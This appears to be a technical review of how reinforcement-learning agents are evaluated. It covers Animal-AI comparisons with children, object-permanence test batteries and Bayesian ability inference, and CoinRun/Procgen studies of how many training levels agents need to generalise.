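Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues found no significant difference between agents and children on levels 1 and 2 and concluded that agents match children at basic navigation. The evidence for level 1 is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which misses significance only after a correction for testing ten levels. The filter had also removed nearly half the agents for doing badly on level 1. The remaining agents, selected for being able to reach food in the open, were almost as good at it as children.

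Agents that failed a level on average could still pass some of its tasks. On level 3, ironbar passed both tasks with ramps and did badly on both detours, while Trrrrr passed one of the detours and failed the ramps. Level 6 is meant to test whether agents cope with changed colours and shapes, but two of the four tasks drawn from it were detours round a fence, which these agents found hard whatever the colours. In the full competition, the agents that beat the hand-written program passed 35% of the weak generalisation tests, twice their rate on detours. So the four tasks probably make the agents look worse at generalising than the whole level would.

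The children struggled with level 10 too. One of its problems is pulling in an object with a horizontal string, which infants can do in real life at about 42 weeks. In the arena a player can only push, so to draw food out with a hook, the player must turn away from the food or reverse into the handle. The hook is also too large to see all at once. If ten-year-olds fail under these conditions, an agent's failure is poor evidence that it lacks an understanding of tools, and so are the very low tool-use scores in the competition.

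### Two agents with the same total

Trrrrr and ironbar differed by less than 0.002 in mean accuracy, but they scored their points on different levels. Compared with the children, ironbar was at the 97th percentile on level 1 and the 1st on level 6, while Trrrrr was at the 46th on level 1 and the 18th on level 6.

Their results on delayed gratification are particularly odd. In a level-2 task, one green ball and then two gold ones roll off a ramp, and collecting the gold first gives a higher score. Trrrrr failed this task and ironbar succeeded, but the results were reversed in a similar level-7 task where the lights go out at intervals. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suggest that neither agent could delay gratification, and that each succeeded because of some detail of the configuration. An ability that works only some of the time would produce the same results, since each agent's score on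 each task comes from one configuration. Running both agents on all the delayed gratification configurations would help decide between these explanations.

The researchers also saw an expected side effect of rewarding Trrrrr for upward movement during training. In an object-permanence task where food dropped into a hole, the agent circled on a large ramp instead of searching. But ironbar, which was not reported to have this habit, failed the same task, so the ramp may not be why Trrrrr failed.

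Both agents beat the average child on two of the lights-out tasks, but they may not have had a better internal model of the arena. The simulator gives an agent its speed as numbers at every step, whereas a child has to judge speed from the screen while steering.

### Changing the colours

Tasks in different levels differ in many ways, so Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks meant to differ in only one way. In one pair, the agents had to reach food in a plain arena and in an arena with oddly coloured walls, floor and ceiling.

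The same 30 agents took both tests, so the researchers could calculate each agent's change in accuracy. The paired t-test, which divides the average change by its standard error, gave t(29) = 24.21. The average change was therefore about 4.4 times the standard deviation of the changes (24.21/√30), so the new arena's effect varied little between agents compared with its average size.

A second test, the Wilcoxon test, ranks the 30 changes by size, from 1 for the smallest to 30 for the largest, and adds up the ranks of those that go in one direction. All 30 ranks total 465, and the result was 464. The missing point is rank 1, so the agent with the smallest change went in one direction and the other 29 went in the opposite direction. The article does not give the two means, but agents did so badly on level 6 that accuracy almost certainly fell in the coloured arena.

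This is strong evidence that the agents were sensitive to the arena's colours, which should not matter. Most likely, they had trained mainly with the default colours and had learned to recognise food, walls or open floor partly by those colours. Chance cannot plausibly explain the result. Neither can a lack of navigation skill, because the filter had kept only agents that could usually reach food in the open, and the coloured arena was not designed to be harder to move around in.

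However, the statistics cannot show that colour was the only difference. If the food was also further away in one arena, every agent would have lost some accuracy for that reason alone, and the changes would still have been very consistent. The article's results section labels the coloured task 6-9-1, but its discussion names 6-29-2, which the results describe as an escape maze. If the comparison used the maze, its walls could explain much of the fall. Running each agent on two versions of one configuration file that differ only in colour would settle this. Repeating the experiment with several colour schemes would show whether any colour change lowers accuracy or only certain colours do.

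Trrrrr succeeded in task 6-9-1, so agents that learn from images can avoid this weakness. Randomising wall and floor colours in training can teach an agent to ignore them.

### Changing the starting position

A second comparison used two detours round a Y-shaped fence. In one, the food was between the arms of the Y and the agent started outside, facing the point where the arms meet. In the other, the agent started between the arms and the food was at that point. The researchers compared the agents' accuracy on each detour with their accuracy on a level-3 detour round a barrier of plain blocks.

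The difference from the level-3 task was significant with the agent inside the Y (t(29) = 2.26, p = 0.031) but not with the food inside (t(29) = 2.01, p = 0.054). Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues took this as a hint that swapping the positions mattered, and that the agents relied on shortcuts rather than a real ability to make detours, which would have worked in both cases.

That conclusion does not follow. The two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, but the results behind them are almost the same. If the standard error was 0.05 in both comparisons, the average differences from the level-3 task would be about 0.100 and 0.113, and the two fence tasks would differ by only 0.013. For that difference to be significant, its standard error would have to be about 0.006, an eighth of the value assumed for the other two. The p-value of 0.031 is also above the 0.025 threshold that would apply after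 correcting for two comparisons.

The obvious solution is to compare the two fence tasks agent by agent, but the article does not report this comparison. Even then, it could miss an effect of starting position if it used only averages. If ten agents passed only the first task and ten others passed only the second, the averages would be equal, although the results of 20 agents would depend on the starting position. Counting the agents that passed only the first task and those that passed only the second would reveal this.

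One agent, Trrrrr, did switch. It did well when the food was inside the Y and very badly when the agent itself started there. This is more interesting than the two p-values, but it comes from one agent on one configuration of each kind. The starting position could matter even to an agent that doesn't plan routes. An agent that just presses towards food may slide along the outside of a slanting fence and partly round it, but from the inside, the same pressing wedges it into the corner. A pair of configurations like this could therefore be a useful test for a steering habit, if the experimenter varied the length and angle of the arms and ran many configurations of each kind.

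### Training new agents on the published tests

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later trained two new agents on part of the published test set. One used PPO, the algorithm that Trrrrr and ironbar had both built on. The other used Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and improves its policy by training inside that model.

Training ran for 25 million steps in 11 stages. The first stage used one variant of each of the 30 level-1 tasks for two million steps. The second added one variant of each level-2 task, and each later stage added the next level, until the tenth covered all 300 tasks. In the eleventh stage, the agents trained for five million more steps on the same 300 configurations.

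Under this schedule, the agent practised far more on the easy levels than on the hard ones. If the steps in each stage were spread evenly, each level-1 configuration received about 212,000 steps and each level-10 configuration about 23,000. With time limits of 250 to 1,000 steps, 23,000 steps equals roughly 23 to 93 full-length episodes. That is very little practice for a task in which the agent gets no food until it has pushed the right object in the right direction.

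The researchers tested both agents on all 900 configurations, including the 300 used for training. The other 600 were new variants of trained tasks. Unlike in 2019, no task was held out.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues report pass rates for each level but do not separate the seen variants from the new ones. This matters because the same total can hide very different agents. If s is the pass rate on seen configurations and u the rate on unseen ones, then

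$$\text{overall pass rate} = \tfrac{1}{3}s + \tfrac{2}{3}u$$

An agent that passes 30% of both the seen and the new configurations scores 30% overall. An agent that passes 60% of the seen configurations and 15% of the new ones gets the same score, although much of its score comes from memorisation. An agent that memorised every training configuration and failed everything else would score 33%, close to the 35% average of the 2019 agents that beat the hand-written program. The researchers have published their data, so separating the results for seen and new configurations should take little work.

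Neither agent came close to memorising the tests. Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th in the 2019 competition and PPO 61st out of 64, while an agent choosing random actions would have placed 60th. A hand-written program that steers towards food and turns when it gets stuck would have placed 27th, though it had the advantage of sensors that identify the kind of object in each direction. If anything, these ranks overstate the two trained agents' ability, because they had practised on a third of the test.

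A broken set-up alone doesn't explain PPO's result, because PPO clearly beat the random agent after one million training steps in a separate experiment, where the agent has to collect food that falls from a tree. PPO also had at least as much training as one successful entrant, ironbar, which came second in 2019 after 20 million steps. But ironbar used a customised version of PPO, slightly larger images and its own training configurations, any of which could account for the difference. The researchers leave better training schedules to future work.

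One plausible problem is that the new agents trained repeatedly on the same 300 fixed layouts, whereas Trrrrr trained on partly randomised ones. Researchers could test this by training PPO twice for the same number of steps, once on the fixed layouts and once on layouts with random positions, and comparing the two resulting agents on the 600 unseen variants.

### What an odds ratio of 47 means

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues summarise the differences between agents with odds ratios and write that children are 47 times more likely to pass than chance. This misreads the number. The odds of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing:

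$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

A 50% chance has odds of 1, and a 75% chance has odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one player's odds by another's.

In the researchers' statistical model, children have about a 70% probability of passing a level-1 test (2.28/3.28) and the random agent has about a 5% probability (0.0483/1.0483), so children are about 15 times as likely to pass. The children's odds of passing are 47.2 times as high, at 2.28 compared with 0.0483. This ratio is larger because odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, and children are also less likely to fail.

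The table below applies the same conversion to all the players, on level 1 and on level 9, the hardest level in the model.

| Player | Odds ratio | Level 1 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 1 | 5% | 0.9% |
| PPO | 0.62 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Hand-written program | 6.2 | 23% | 5% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.5 | 24% | 5% |
| ironbar | 21.9 | 51% | 16% |
| Trrrrr | 22.1 | 52% | 16% |
| Children | 47.2 | 70% | 30% |

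On level 9, children are about 34 times as likely to pass as the random agent, although the odds ratio is still 47. The two numbers get closer as passing becomes rarer, because odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, which is then near 1 for everyone. The article's text gives the ratio for ironbar and Trrrrr as 19, while its table gives about 22. PPO's ratio of 0.62 is not significantly different from 1, so PPO did no better than the random agent, but there is no good evidence that it did worse.

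The percentages in the table come from the fitted model and can differ from the observed pass rates, which are a better guide for any particular level. The model assumes that the odds ratio between any two players is the same on every level, but the 2022 study found that the gap between children and agents varies greatly by level. The newer results also contradict the assumption. Trrrrr and ironbar passed more level-1 tests than the children did, while the model puts the children 18 points ahead. The children's figures also come from 40 configurations, with double the time, and include the seven children whom the earlier study filtered out.

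These appear to be the latest reinforcement learning results on the full test set. The article came out in 2025, but Dreamer-v3 dates from 2023 and PPO from 2017, so the ranks are weak evidence of how an agent trained with the best methods of 2026 would score. In 2024, a team including several of the same researchers gave language models the same 40 tasks as the children, without training them in the arena.

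Atari games provide a better-controlled version of the matched-task comparison for trained agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents trained only on the original versions of 17 games, for 200 million frames each, and then played versions with one to four kinds of modification. Each result covers 30 episodes with randomly varied starting states, spread over three random seeds. This repetition makes it possible to tell a real effect of the modification from an unlucky run. The children's study used single configurations, so its results could not show that difference for any one agent.

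## Testing whether agents track hidden objects

The competition agents that beat the hand-written program passed only 8% of the object-permanence tests, and because they also had trouble with walls, it was unclear how much of the failure was due to poor memory. A high score would have been hard to interpret too. If food rolls behind a wall on the left and the agent goes left and finds it, the agent may have kept track of the food, or it may have a habit of turning left, looking behind walls, or going to the last place where it saw something green.

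An agent has object permanence, in the behavioural sense, if it acts as though objects continue to exist when it cannot perceive them. Psychologists disagree about when infants acquire this ability because different measures give different ages. Infants start to reach for hidden objects at around 8 to 10 months, but even then they search in the wrong place after watching the object move to a new hiding place. Studies that measure how long infants look at surprising events put the ability at about three months. Reaching tests may underestimate infants because reaching also takes coordination, and looking-time studies may overestimate them because infants may just look longer at anything new. Tests of simulated agents can underestimate or overestimate object permanence for similar reasons.

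### The O-PIAAGETS battery

Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, presented a large set of object permanence tests called O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites), apparently after Jean Piaget, who studied object permanence in children. The tests run in the same arena as the competition, which had 90 configurations for object permanence. O-PIAAGETS has over 13,000, plus more than 250,000 basic ones that an agent can solve without object permanence, according to *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, a 2023 study by John Burden and colleagues that uses some of the tests.

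The numbers are so large because the designers varied many features of each task, including the food's size, distance and direction, how long it stays out of sight, how many places could hide it, the colour of the walls, and whether the arena contains ramps, platforms or "lava" (red zones that end an episode).

Two later studies used three of the battery's experimental designs. The cup test comes from experiments on primates, in which an experimenter hides a reward under one of three identical cups and the animal may lift only one. In the grid test, the agent watches from a large ramp as food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and must then drop into that hole. In the chick test, which comes from experiments on day-old chicks, food rolls to one side of the arena and ends up behind a wall.

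### A cup test and its control

In the arena's version of the cup test, the agent watches a green ball drop behind one of three walls of equal width. A separate ramp leads into the space behind each wall. The agent can't get back out once it goes in, so it has only one choice and can't search each place in turn.

The control has the same layout, but the walls are transparent or missing, so the food stays in view. An agent that fails the control has a problem other than tracking hidden food, perhaps with climbing ramps. If it passes the control but fails with opaque walls, it probably failed because the food was hidden.

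An agent that only steers towards visible food can pass the control, but it has nothing to steer towards when the walls are opaque. A fixed movement, such as forward and then left, works only when the food is on that side. But an agent can pass the cup test by going to where it last saw the food, without expecting the food to still exist.

Some versions of the chick test are meant to expose this habit. The simulator holds the agent still while the food starts to roll, and turns off the lights while the food is still the same distance from both sides. When the lights come back on, the food is behind a wall and the place where the agent last saw it is empty. The agent has to use the way the food was rolling, or the fact that only one wall is tall enough to hide it, to work out where it could have gone. An agent that always goes behind the largest wall would pass many of these tests, but that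 strategy would not help in the cup test, where the walls are equally wide, or in the grid test, which has no walls.

An agent with both habits could still pass most of the tests in the battery. It would go to where it last saw the food, or behind the largest wall if the lights had gone out. An agent trained on both designs could plausibly learn this rule, which is a good reason to keep at least one design out of training.

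Later tests don't always include such a check. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes an arena for an agent with limbs, where food moves behind a wall from one side. A barrier divides the space behind the wall, with the food in one half and a hole in the other. The agent seems able to pass just by going to the side where the food disappeared. In the harder levels, the food moves faster, so the agent sees it for less time, but the same strategy still works.

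### Trained agents, children and a program without memory

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the three designs to test agents trained with PPO and Dreamer-v3. They trained five agents with each algorithm, for 2 to 10 million steps. The first agent trained only on basic tasks, such as going round a wall or up a ramp. The second also trained on 300 of the controls, and the third on all of them. The fourth and fifth also trained on 300 of the hidden-food tests, so only the first three had no practice on these tests.

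Each agent then took 4,202 tests, of which 1,830 required object permanence. The first comparison group was agents that moved at random, to measure chance performance. The second was a hand-written program that approached visible food, avoided red zones and went round walls, but remembered nothing. The third was 30 children aged 4 to 7, who played a selection of the tests, including 38 with hidden food. The children first did a tutorial on basic and control tasks, which they could repeat as often as they liked. Half took the hidden-food tests in one random order and half in the reverse order, which avoids the fixed-order problem of the earlier study.

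The table gives the percentage of tests passed, with a selection of the trained agents.

| Player | Basic | Cup control | Cup hidden | Grid control | Grid hidden | Chick control | Chick hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Hand-written program | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| PPO, basic and all controls | 37 | 6 | 0.3 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
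| Dreamer, basic only | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Dreamer, basic and all controls | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer, basic, 300 controls and 300 hidden | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The published score for the Dreamer agent with basic training is 6.73%, but no whole number of passes out of 126 tests gives that percentage. The agent's overall total implies 11 passes, or 8.73%, so the published figure looks like a misprint, and this report uses 9% instead.

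Voudouris, Liu and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. The scores support this, but what the trained agents lacked is much less clear. We can infer almost nothing about their object permanence from the cup test, because they also failed the cup control. The Dreamer agent that trained on every control passed only 5 of the 432 cup controls afterwards, and whatever caused those failures would also have made it fail the hidden version.

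The grid test is more informative. The same agent passed 70% of the grid controls, where the holes are shallow and the food stays visible, but only 6% of the hidden tests. Practice could explain part of this gap, since the agent had trained on the controls but not on the hidden tests. However, the Dreamer agent trained only on basic tasks had practised neither, and it passed 44% of the controls and 4% of the hidden tests. This is the best evidence in the study that the agents failed because the food was hidden, rather than because of the layout or a lack of practice.

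Even so, forgetting which hole held the food can't fully explain the failures. If the tests are evenly split between 4, 8 and 12 holes, an agent that always dropped into a random hole would pass about 15% of them ((1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12)/3 ≈ 0.15). No trained agent passed more than 6%, so the agents must often have failed to enter any hole or run into some other trouble on the way. With no food in view, they may have had nothing to draw them towards the holes.

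In the chick test, three Dreamer agents did significantly better than the random agents, and two of these had never practised the hidden version. This isn't enough to suggest even partial object permanence, because the hand-written program passed 49% with no memory, perhaps by going round walls until the food came into view. An agent would need to do clearly better than 49% to suggest that it tracks hidden food. The children did, at 68%, though by a smaller margin than in the cup and grid tests.

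Longer training often made the agents worse. The Dreamer agent trained only on basic tasks passed 80% of them, while the one also trained on all the controls passed 18%, fewer than agents that moved at random. The two agents with the longest training, on basic tasks, all controls and 300 hidden tests, passed less than 2% of the whole set. Training had clearly gone wrong, but with only one run per algorithm and training set, the cause could be either the training set or chance. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and training tasks they used, and the study does not show that these algorithms cannot learn to track hidden objects.

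### Comparing an agent's abilities with a test's demands

Comparing a hidden test with its control, as in the grid test, separates two explanations at a time. Burden and colleagues tried to separate many at once. They describe each configuration by its demands, such as the distance to the food, and give the agent an ability measured in the same units. The chance that the agent copes with a demand is

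$$\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{demand}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The chance is 50% when the ability equals the demand, 88% when the ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower.

In a simplified version of their model for hidden food, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(N - d)\;\sigma(M - t)\;\sigma(O - kt)$$

Here N is the agent's navigation ability, M its memory and O its object permanence. The food is at distance d, stays hidden for t seconds, and could be in any of k places. The model multiplies the terms because good memory doesn't help an agent that can't reach the food. If nothing hides the food, the last two terms equal 1. The full model also has terms for vision, ramps, platforms, lava, left or right bias, and random noise.

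In an example with invented numbers, food sits 12 units away behind one of three walls and has been out of sight for 2 seconds. A clumsy agent has N = 10, M = 4 and O = 20. Its chance of passing is σ(−2) × σ(2) × σ(14) = 0.12 × 0.88 × 1.00, or about 10%. A forgetful agent has N = 20, M = 4 and O = 4, so its chance is σ(8) × σ(2) × σ(−2) = 1.00 × 0.88 × 0.12, also about 10%. Because the two agents are about equally likely to fail, a failure on this test doesn't help distinguish them, but two further tests would.

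| Test | Clumsy agent | Forgetful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden food, distance 12 | 10% | 10% |
| Visible food, distance 12 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| Hidden food, distance 6 | 86% | 10% |

Suppose an agent fails the first test and we think it equally likely to be clumsy or forgetful. It then fails a second test, with the food visible at the same distance. If factors outside the model make one result in ten a coin toss, a clumsy agent had an 84% chance of failing the second test and a forgetful agent had a 5% chance. The odds are now about 17 to 1 that the agent is clumsy, and we have no evidence yet that it lacks object permanence.

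The real method works the same way, but with a continuous range of values for every ability. It starts with very few assumptions about the agent. A sampling program then tries many combinations of abilities and gives more weight to those that make the observed passes and failures probable. This produces an estimate of each ability, with a margin of uncertainty. Unlike most statistical methods in psychology, it needs no other agents for comparison, but it needs many varied tests.

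The formula treats object permanence as a quantity, measured in seconds times hiding places, although psychologists usually discuss it as something an animal has or lacks. Measuring it this way makes it hard to separate from memory. Burden and colleagues simulated one agent with object permanence and a weak memory, and another that became confused when there were many hiding places. The method scored both as having reduced object permanence. This is an error if someone who loses track of a ball among twelve cups just has too much to remember, but not if they lack object permanence.

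### Simulated agents, including two impostors

Nobody knows the true abilities of a trained agent, so the researchers could not check the method's estimates against them. They therefore split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 configurations from the battery, using rules such as "passes 95% of the time, but 10% if there is a ramp". The other team saw only the results and tried to work out what each agent could do.

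The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It was right about all five agents with a simple overall pattern, such as passing everything or passing half the tests at random, and about most of the agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as lava or ramps. Its estimates of object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a typical (root mean square) error of 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose rules used only features in the team's model. An error of 0.28 is large, since answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true values were probably closer to the extremes, though, in which case always answering 0.5 would do worse.

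Two of the simulated agents, which the paper calls "fraudsters", had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the food. One of them passed 99% of the tests, and the second team judged both to have object permanence. The battery contained tests that such agents fail, but only 36 of its 2,188 configurations were hidden-food chick tests, and the agents fail only some of those, so their few failures look like noise among 2,000 passes.

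Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the chick tests when an agent does well elsewhere. Another solution is to add a feature to the model that records whether the food is still where the agent last saw it. The impostor with a 99% score failed every test where its habit doesn't work and passed all the others, so even 20 tests where the habit doesn't work would expose it. However, both solutions require the experimenter to think of the habit first, and the experimenter can't get that idea from the statistics.

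The team also checked how well the model predicted results on tests left out of the analysis. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. For the agent that had trouble only with ramps, the model scored 0.060, compared with 0.240 for predicting the agent's average pass rate every time. The model did better than this baseline for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five, including both impostors.

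Good predictions do not guarantee a correct diagnosis, though. One agent could solve basic tasks and all the cup tests but failed every other design. The model predicted its results almost perfectly, with a score of 0.012, but wrongly attributed the failures to weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. The cup tests are the only hidden-food tests in this battery without platforms, so "fails on platforms" and "fails outside cup tests" predict nearly the same results. A new cup test with a platform would distinguish between the two explanations. Held-out tests from the same battery can't because they follow the same pattern, just as new tests from the training distribution can't expose a shortcut.

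### What the method found in real agents

The study analysed real agents only on the simple food-finding tests mentioned earlier. That analysis covered 68 competition entrants and 69 tests, and it did not estimate object permanence. Among entrants with middling scores, Juohmaru passed 54% of the tests and daydayup passed 52%, but their estimated abilities differed. The method gave Juohmaru a navigation ability of 2.50 (on a scale up to 5.3) and a visual ability of 0.92 (up to 1.9). It gave daydayup 3.48 and 0.74, which suggests that daydayup moved around better but had more trouble with small food.

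An average would hide this kind of difference, but the evidence for it is weak. The two navigation estimates differ by less than their margins of uncertainty, which are 1.08 and 1.26. The evidence for biases to one side is even weaker. An agent called Thursday had one of the largest estimated biases, 1.14 with a margin of 0.76, but the method started from 0 with a margin of 1, so the 69 tests had barely narrowed the range.

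The model's predictions are better supported. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, the model predicted results on a held-out fifth of the tests more accurately than average scores did. Agents near 0% or 100% get almost the same result on every test, so there is little to predict.

An obvious next step is to apply the hidden-food model to the ten trained agents from 2024, whose results and controls are public. The model would probably show that navigation explains most of their cup failures, but their grid results would provide some evidence about object permanence.

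### Associative learning as a rival explanation

Even if an agent convincingly passed all of these tests, an old objection from animal research would still apply: associative learning might explain its success. Associative learning strengthens links between situations, actions and rewards that occur together. Many researchers treat it as the default explanation of animal behaviour, in the spirit of Morgan's Canon.

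Associative learning may account for much of the intelligent behaviour seen in animals. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, points to a paradox: researchers in animal cognition play down associative learning, while AI researchers have built associative models that beat people at chess. Lind and Vinken (2021), in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior in non-human animals?*, compared the hypothesis that associative learning underlies all animal learning with the hypothesis that animals also need specialised learning processes. They simulated an associative learner on problems common in animal research and reported that, under certain conditions, it could solve them without any specialised process.

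Lind and Vinken's published scripts run in the Learning Simulator, a program separate from the Animal-AI arena, so their result leaves open whether such a learner could find hidden food from camera images. In principle, an agent could do this without expecting that the food still exists. If it keeps a trace of what it saw a few seconds ago, it can learn to link "food went left" with going left. With enough practice in the chick test, it can also learn to link a tall wall with going behind that wall.

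One reply is that the objection confuses how an agent learned with what it learned. PPO strengthens actions that earn reward, so everything a PPO agent learns comes from a broadly associative process. If one of these agents learned to store the position of hidden food and update it as the food rolled in the dark, it would have object permanence in the behavioural sense. Calling the agent "associative" would correctly describe its training but would not indicate what it could do next.

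Another reply is that "association" must be made specific before it can be tested. An agent that links the last sighting to a movement should pass the cup test and fail when the lights go out. An agent that links tall walls to food should do the reverse. Both are good hypotheses that the battery can test. If defenders of the associative account add a new link after each failed prediction, the account will fit any result and predict none. Defenders of object permanence can protect their account in the same way by blaming each failure on poor navigation. The formulas above are useful partly because they require both sides to commit to predictions in advance.

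*The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* (2024) makes a similar argument for an audience of animal researchers. It describes a study of problem solving in cockatoos in which computational models helped identify plausible mechanisms more precisely than behavioural experiments alone. Associative theories already have such models, including some for apparent planning and tool use, which gives them an advantage over rival theories stated only in words.

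An agent's training history also matters, because associations depend on earlier experiences. An agent that has practised a thousand blackout tests may pass the next one through a learned link to tall walls. That explanation is much weaker for an agent that has never experienced a blackout, or for a day-old chick. Experimenters can control everything a simulated agent has experienced, which they can rarely do with animals. The 2024 study used this control to keep hidden food out of three of its five training sets, but its agents failed too often for the study to test either account.

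### Looking at behaviour as well as scores

Mitchell's 2025 lecture and the 2025 article by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, both described earlier, urge AI researchers to adopt the controls that psychologists use. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, add that testing one ability at a time can miss the main difficulty. Their review of AI tests of object understanding found that benchmarks can detect separate abilities, such as dividing an image into objects or recognising what an object is good for, but cannot detect when a system fails to combine them. If the test designer supplies a list of objects and their positions, the system does not have to identify and locate the objects itself.

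The Animal-AI tests avoid this problem because an agent gets only a camera image and its speed, and has to work out everything else itself. However, a failure could then come from any part of the process. Testing abilities separately makes failures easier to explain but passes less meaningful than testing them together. A battery with both hidden tests and controls can offer some of the advantages of both approaches, provided the agents pass enough controls.

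The pass rate leaves out much of what an agent does. In the cup test, an agent fails if it climbs the wrong ramp, falls into lava on the way to the correct one, or stays where it started. Only the first suggests that it lost track of the food. The simulator records the agent's position and speed at every step, and Voudouris, Liu and colleagues used these records to analyse the agents' choices, but left the results out of their short paper. It would be especially useful to know how often each agent chose the correct ramp first. An agent that headed for the correct ramp in 80% of its attempts but fell off each time would score zero, the same as an agent that never moved, even though it had probably kept track of the food, or at least of where it last saw it.

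## CoinRun and Procgen: how many training levels an agent needs

When an agent fails an Animal-AI test, it is often unclear whether it had trained on too few layouts. The PPO agent that would have placed 61st in the 2019 competition had trained on 300 fixed layouts, and nobody trained a copy of it on 3,000. Researchers at OpenAI did vary the number of training levels in video games, first in CoinRun and then in Procgen, a set of 16 games.

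CoinRun and the other Procgen games are arcade games, not cognitive tests. A player mostly has to recognise objects on the screen and react in time, and the standard versions need little or no memory. The games matter here because a program generates every level (one configuration of a game), so an experimenter can set exactly how many levels an agent trains on.

### How CoinRun generates levels

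Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is for collecting a single coin at the far right. Touching a stationary or moving obstacle along the way ends the episode. A good player needs 50 to 500 steps per level, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

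The program builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion, so two randomly chosen seeds almost never give the same level.

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode. They then tested all nine on new levels from the same program, without further training. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets for each of two neural networks, a small one with three image-processing layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the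 agent got the coin, for some of the training-set sizes.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
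| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a generalisation gap of about 33 points. The deeper network's gap fell to 19 points at 500 levels, 7 at 2,000 and less than 1 at 16,000.

An agent could earn much of the 67% score on new levels without any skill. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) estimated that in a later version of the game, an agent that can't see the screen would score 5 out of 10, which means getting the coin in about half the levels. The two versions differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but training on 100 levels seems to have taught the agents little that carried over to new ones.

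### Why more levels change what an agent learns

The agent with unlimited levels played about two million of them, or roughly 128 steps per level. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times.

After 20,000 attempts at the same level, a network can learn to recognise a particular arrangement of platforms and jump there. This earns as much reward as learning to jump whenever a saw is close, but it is useful only in that level. With 16,000 levels, the network has to memorise far more of these responses and gets less practice at each. Jumping when a saw is close helps in thousands of levels, so experience from all of them strengthens the same rule. As the number of levels grows, this general rule becomes easier to learn than the memorised responses.

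Results from a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, fit this account well. It scatters several coins across a larger level and gives 1 point per coin, plus 9 for collecting them all. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged less on their training levels, 10.4, but more on new ones, 8.9. With unlimited levels, both scores were about 16. We would expect the training score to dip at 1,600 levels if that were too many to memorise but too few to teach a good general policy.

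In their CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues attribute the renewed rise in the training score to the mix of easy and hard levels. With more training levels, the agent has more chances to learn a skill on one level and use it on another. Memorisation alone cannot explain the rise, because more levels should make memorising harder.

The number of levels an agent needs varies greatly between games. Cobbe and colleagues also tested the deeper network, with a memory layer added, on random mazes where the agent sees only the area around it. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones, a gap of about 12 points. The same number of levels left almost no gap in CoinRun, and the maze gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. Training on 300 layouts would have been far too few in CoinRun, but the Animal-AI tests have different graphics, controls and goals, so we can't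 tell from these figures whether 300 was too few there.

### Regularisation

Generating more levels is cheap in CoinRun but can be expensive elsewhere, so the researchers also looked for ways to learn more from a fixed set. Regularisation changes the training process to make a network less likely to fit the details of its training set. Cobbe and colleagues tried four common methods on agents with 500 training levels:

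- L2 regularisation, which penalises large connection weights
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- data augmentation, which here covers random rectangles of the image with random colours
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network

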